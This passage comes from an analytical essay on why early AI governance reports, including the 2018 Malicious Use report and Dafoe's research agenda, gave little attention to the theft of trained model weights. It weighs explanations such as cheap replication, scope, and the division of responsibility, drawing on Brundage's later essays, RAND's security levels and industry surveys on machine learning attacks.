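Most of the testimony comes from Brundage. Two months after the Malicious Use report came out, he summarised it on a podcast by the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018). His examples of misuse were fake news, terrorist attacks with drones, and hacking. In February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, 80,000 Hours interviewed him, Jack Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell (*Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*). In that interview, Brundage said that a trained system is easy to copy.

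Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2018 report, returned to the subject years later. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, his essay from shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, argued that protecting weights is difficult but worth the effort. He also spent nearly half an hour discussing how to secure weights on *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, a podcast from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The host, Gregory Allen, was another co-author of the 2018 report, so at least two of its authors have since given the subject much more time. But a person's views in 2025 are weak evidence of why he left something out in 2018, and most of the explanations have to rest on the text or on inference.

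### Did the scope rules exclude it?

The scope rules explain very little, since they cover stealing a model in order to attack someone. Brundage and colleagues generally said so when they excluded a subject, and theft isn't among the excluded threats, which they called "real, important, and urgent" on page 11. They also discussed espionage and model extraction without suggesting that either was out of scope. Dafoe's agenda had a much wider scope but contains even less about theft, the opposite of what we would expect if scope were the reason.

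Their point of view may explain more. They described their subject as the intentional use of AI to cause outcomes that are harmful "from the victim's point of view" (p. 11). In most of their stories, the victim is a member of the public or an organisation, and the attacker already has the AI. They treat the developer as someone who might publish too freely, and rarely as a victim.

The 2020 report treated the developer as the party whose promises needed checking, and Dafoe's agenda treated it as a competitor in a race. These starting points don't rule out considering the theft of trained models, but none of them leads naturally to it. This explanation is an inference, but unlike the scope rules, it fits all three documents.

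### Was there anything worth stealing?

In 2018 the most open research groups let anyone download their trained models, so there was no reason to steal them. If this explains the neglect, theft should come up mostly in discussions of things that had not been published. The 2018 passages on tempting classifiers and on espionage fit this explanation, since both concern things that developers keep private.

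Openness is a good explanation for 2018, a partial one for 2020 and a poor one for Dafoe. It also works less well for OpenAI's report on GPT-2, which barely mentioned theft even though OpenAI had an unpublished model to guard for most of 2019. Dafoe was writing about laboratories that might stop publishing altogether, so he could hardly have assumed that there would be nothing to steal.

Even an unpublished model may not be worth stealing if it is easy to rebuild. Suppose each attempt to steal it costs S and succeeds with probability p. A thief who keeps trying until he succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so he should prefer theft to replication only if

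S / p < R,

where R is the cost of building an equivalent. If an attempt costs $1 million and works a quarter of the time, theft costs $4 million on average. Nobody would pay that for GPT-2, when two students could build something similar for about $50,000. But RAND cited an estimate of $78 million to train GPT-4, about 1,500 times as much, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At those prices theft looks like a bargain.

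The first two figures are invented, and the inequality leaves out the risk of getting caught. It also treats S as a fixed cost. RAND pointed out that states build hacking tools once and use them many times, so one more operation costs them far less than the whole programme did. Theft may therefore have become worthwhile for states well before it did for anyone else.

The 2018 report and OpenAI's report on GPT-2 support this explanation better than any other, since both pointed out that others could rebuild such systems. Brundage's remark in the 80,000 Hours interview also fits. He said that the ease of copying a trained system had implications for "how you release things, like our decision today". That ease of copying also makes weights attractive to a thief, but he applied it to publication.

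By 2025 Brundage was arguing with people who still thought model weights hardly mattered. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to have matched an OpenAI model for a few million dollars. Brundage replied that the true cost was much higher, that the next models would cost far more, and that some weights would always be worth guarding, such as those trained on very sensitive data. He also expected training a model to soon cost more than the Stuxnet attack, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

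The best explanation for why the two Brundage reports gave so little attention to theft is probably that trained models were cheap to replicate. That doesn't excuse Dafoe's inattention to it, because the leading laboratory he describes is many months ahead and has something its rivals can't yet build.

### What other organisations worried about in 2020

If everyone had thought that models weren't worth stealing, companies outside the report writers' circle should have been unconcerned too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence from the time. It reports interviews that Microsoft staff conducted at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. They spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations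 had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and government. None were start-ups, and most were based in the United States or Europe.

The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks and asked each organisation to choose the one that would affect it most.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 10 |
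| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors hidden in a model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (misleading inputs) | 2 |
| Five other attacks | 0 |

Model stealing came second when 28 organisations each chose one attack. The published numbers add up to 29, so one of them must be wrong, but stealing was still clearly ahead of adversarial examples, which got far more attention in the 2018 report. A large retailer said it would be worrying if someone could reverse engineer the proprietary algorithm it relied on.

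This suggests that some people in 2020 did think models were valuable, but it is weak evidence about weight theft. Siva Kumar and colleagues used "model stealing" to mean extraction through queries, and their example was the 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues. None of the 11 attacks was simply copying the weight file. The organisations also differed from OpenAI, since only two built their machine learning systems from scratch. Ten relied on services from companies such as Amazon and Google, so some may have had no weight file of their own.

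In a later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), eight participants called model stealing relevant because of their intellectual property, and five because a competitor would profit. Among those who thought it irrelevant, 13 said it didn't matter for their use of AI, and seven said outsiders couldn't query their models. Three said they replaced their models so often that old copies were worth little. These are sensible reasons, and the last is another case of replication making theft less important, because the owner can rebuild the model so easily that a thief gains little from today's version.

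### Whose job was it?

Governance researchers may have thought that protecting a company's files was the company's responsibility. They usually look for problems that companies won't solve by themselves, and a company already has a reason to protect its property. This would explain why Brundage and colleagues told developers in 2018 to follow cybersecurity best practices but didn't say which ones. It would also explain their remark about "secure" data centres, which reads as if someone else had already dealt with security.

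People in industry had a similar attitude. All the organisations in the 2020 interviews said AI security mattered to them, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with fraudulent emails and ordinary malware. Organisations that bought AI as a service expected the provider to secure it. In the 2022 survey, one participant dismissed model stealing as "a business model issue, not a technical issue".

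This view is weak because a company bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a security measure costs $2 million and cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 10%. If a theft would cost the company $10 million, the measure saves it $1 million on average, so the company won't pay for it. If the theft would also do $200 million of damage to other people, the measure is worth $21 million to society on average. Brundage made a similar point in his essay, that a theft the public never hears about may harm national security without hurting the company.

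RAND gave this as a reason for outsiders to get involved. Its researchers accepted that companies must make their own security plans, partly because companies can't publish all the details. But the researchers worried that one security team's peculiar view of the threats could affect many people outside the company. They also noted that discussions about commercial companies often leave out attacks by states.

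No author appears to have given this reason for leaving theft to the companies, so it remains an inference. It is plausible for 2018 but harder to believe of the 2020 report, because that report's whole purpose was to find ways for outsiders to check what companies did.

### Did states seem unstoppable?

Writers who believe that intelligence services will get whatever they want have little reason to recommend security measures against theft. The 2018 passage on espionage somewhat suggests this belief, since it treats spying as something well-resourced actors can simply do. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was also meant mainly to hinder less capable attackers.

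Some of the experts RAND consulted supported this view, saying that no system could ever significantly hinder the most capable states. Others thought level 3 security would be enough against everyone. In 2024, RAND itself judged level 5 "currently not possible". It also found that even organisations that had invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, had suffered severe breaches.

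Brundage called people who hold this view "security doomers", and thought them reasonable but wrong. He had several replies:

- Some very attractive targets do stay safe. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and the secret keys that protect much of the world's online commerce are routinely kept from thieves.
- Weights are large, and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. A data centre can let questions and answers through and block terabytes of outgoing data.
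- Companies don't each have to solve the whole problem. Governments can pay for research, and companies can publish what works.

He wanted theft to cost much more than rebuilding the model, that is, to raise S/p well above R. He thought most algorithmic secrets were too costly to protect, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. RAND has since been a little more optimistic. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five levels of protection for know-how, much like those for weights. RAND agreed that know-how is harder to protect than weights, but thought companies could substantially reduce the risk. It also thought most leading developers might already be taking the lower-level measures.

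The pessimistic view explains little beyond the tone of one passage. Brundage's essay shows that the view was common enough by 2025 for him to argue against it, but not that he or his co-authors held it in 2018. Pessimism about stopping states can't explain why they wrote so little about criminals and employees, whom a developer can do a good deal to stop. People who thought copying was inevitable would probably not have suggested a chip to prevent it.

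### Were they afraid of encouraging secrecy?

This fear appears in sources ranging from the 2018 warning about excuses for secrecy to Dafoe's questions about national security. Brundage and colleagues also wrote that one reason for their work was to prevent delays to AI's benefits (p. 10).

Some AI researchers were also reluctant to deal with the people who know most about espionage. Clark said in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI researchers were probably talking to militaries too little, and that stigmas were emerging about what people could say on AI policy. He was talking about the safety of weapons, not theft. But a developer that wants to keep out foreign spies will eventually need advice from its own country's security services, and RAND thought level 5 would probably require their help.

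It is less clear that this fear kept theft out of the reports. The authors openly proposed that researchers withhold some of their results, which was far more controversial than securing files that were already withheld. Dafoe wrote that leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. People willing to say these things in public were probably not too nervous to recommend basic security measures.

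Strict security does reduce openness, though. Brundage wrote in 2025 that requiring security clearances for everyone at the leading American companies wasn't viable, because so many essential employees aren't citizens. If a company tells each employee only what they need to know, fewer people can spot mistakes. Anyone who foresaw such measures in 2018 might have hesitated to take the first steps toward them. The fear probably explains why the reports were cautious in general, and it may have discouraged anything like levels 4 and 5, but it doesn't explain the absence of levels 1 to 3.

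### Did they lack expertise?

This claim is mostly wrong about the 2018 report. The security specialists Ross Anderson and Ben Laurie attended the Oxford workshop, and two of the report's authors, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, worked at the security firm Endgame. Siva Kumar and colleagues later thanked Hyrum Anderson, by then at Microsoft, and Brundage for their help, so the report's authors also stayed in touch with people who studied attacks on machine learning.

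However, attending a workshop isn't the same as writing a report. The meeting's rules prevent anyone from attributing remarks, so Ross Anderson or Laurie may have warned about theft and found that the writers had other priorities, or may have thought it too obvious to mention.

The authors may have lacked experience in defending a company against intelligence services, which takes different skills from disguising malware or fooling a classifier. According to RAND, even some senior security experts are unfamiliar with certain tools of the most capable states, or assume that those tools can't work. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of attacks by such states that they knew of had never become public. RAND interviewed people from government to fill this gap, and OpenAI has apparently hired such people.

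The other two documents fit the explanation better. Dafoe wrote alone and admitted the limits of his expertise, and the 2020 report relied on specialists to draft the sections on mechanisms. Zabel and Muehlhauser's account of how hard it was to hire a security expert suggests that they were scarce in these circles. A shortage of the right specialists, rather than general ignorance of computer security, is therefore plausibly part of the reason model theft got so little attention, though this is an inference.

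### Was the neglect reasonable?

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) was arguably right to give model theft little space. It covered a very broad subject over a five-year horizon, and other threats were already appearing. Brundage told Y Combinator that fake pornographic videos made with AI became a news story while he and his colleagues were writing the report, so they added a passage about them. No theft of a trained model had made the news in the same way. Most models were cheap to rebuild, and nobody could say which would be dangerous enough to justify expensive protection.

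Some of the later advice would also have been useless at the time. One of RAND's main measures at level 4 is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. It works because the weights of a large model take up so much space. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each. The largest GPT-2 would take 100 minutes, and the 100-megabyte image classifier described at the start of this report would take less than two. A developer might well notice a leak that lasts three weeks, but these shorter ones could end before anyone checked the alarm.

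However, security takes years to build, so recommendations have to come before the security is needed. RAND warned that some of the measures for its highest level might take years to implement, and advised developers in a hurry to start on the slow ones while still working on the basics. Confidential computing is one example. Brundage and colleagues asked for secure AI chips in 2018, and in mid-2024 RAND still considered the technology too immature for everyday use on large models. Nobody can say how much faster progress would have been if the reports had pressed harder, but the developers reportedly still at or below level 3 in December 2026 could have benefited from an earlier start.

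Theft was not a remote threat in 2018 either. Hackers had already stolen trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies in Operation Aurora, an attack that came to light eight years before the 2018 report. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that American spy agencies had carried out 231 cyber operations in a single year. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote a February 2019 report in which the market research firm Gartner told companies to prepare for "model theft". In March 2023, about a month after the five-year period in the 2018 report ended, a Meta language model leaked onto the internet. RAND cited this and a later leak from the French company Mistral, and counted at least one of them as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

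Two or three sentences of early advice would have been enough. A developer of any size can keep its unpublished models on a few servers, limit who can copy them and record who does. Those measures would have suited the 6 gigabytes of GPT-2 as well as they suit a model a thousand times larger. It was reasonable not to write a report like RAND's in 2018, without the interviews and large models it drew on. Leaving theft out of lists of open questions is harder to defend, because an entry takes up a single line. Appendix B of the 2018 report includes the question of how to detect a customer who is extracting a model, but not how to detect an intruder who is copying one. Dafoe's agenda, which looked furthest ahead, includes neither question.
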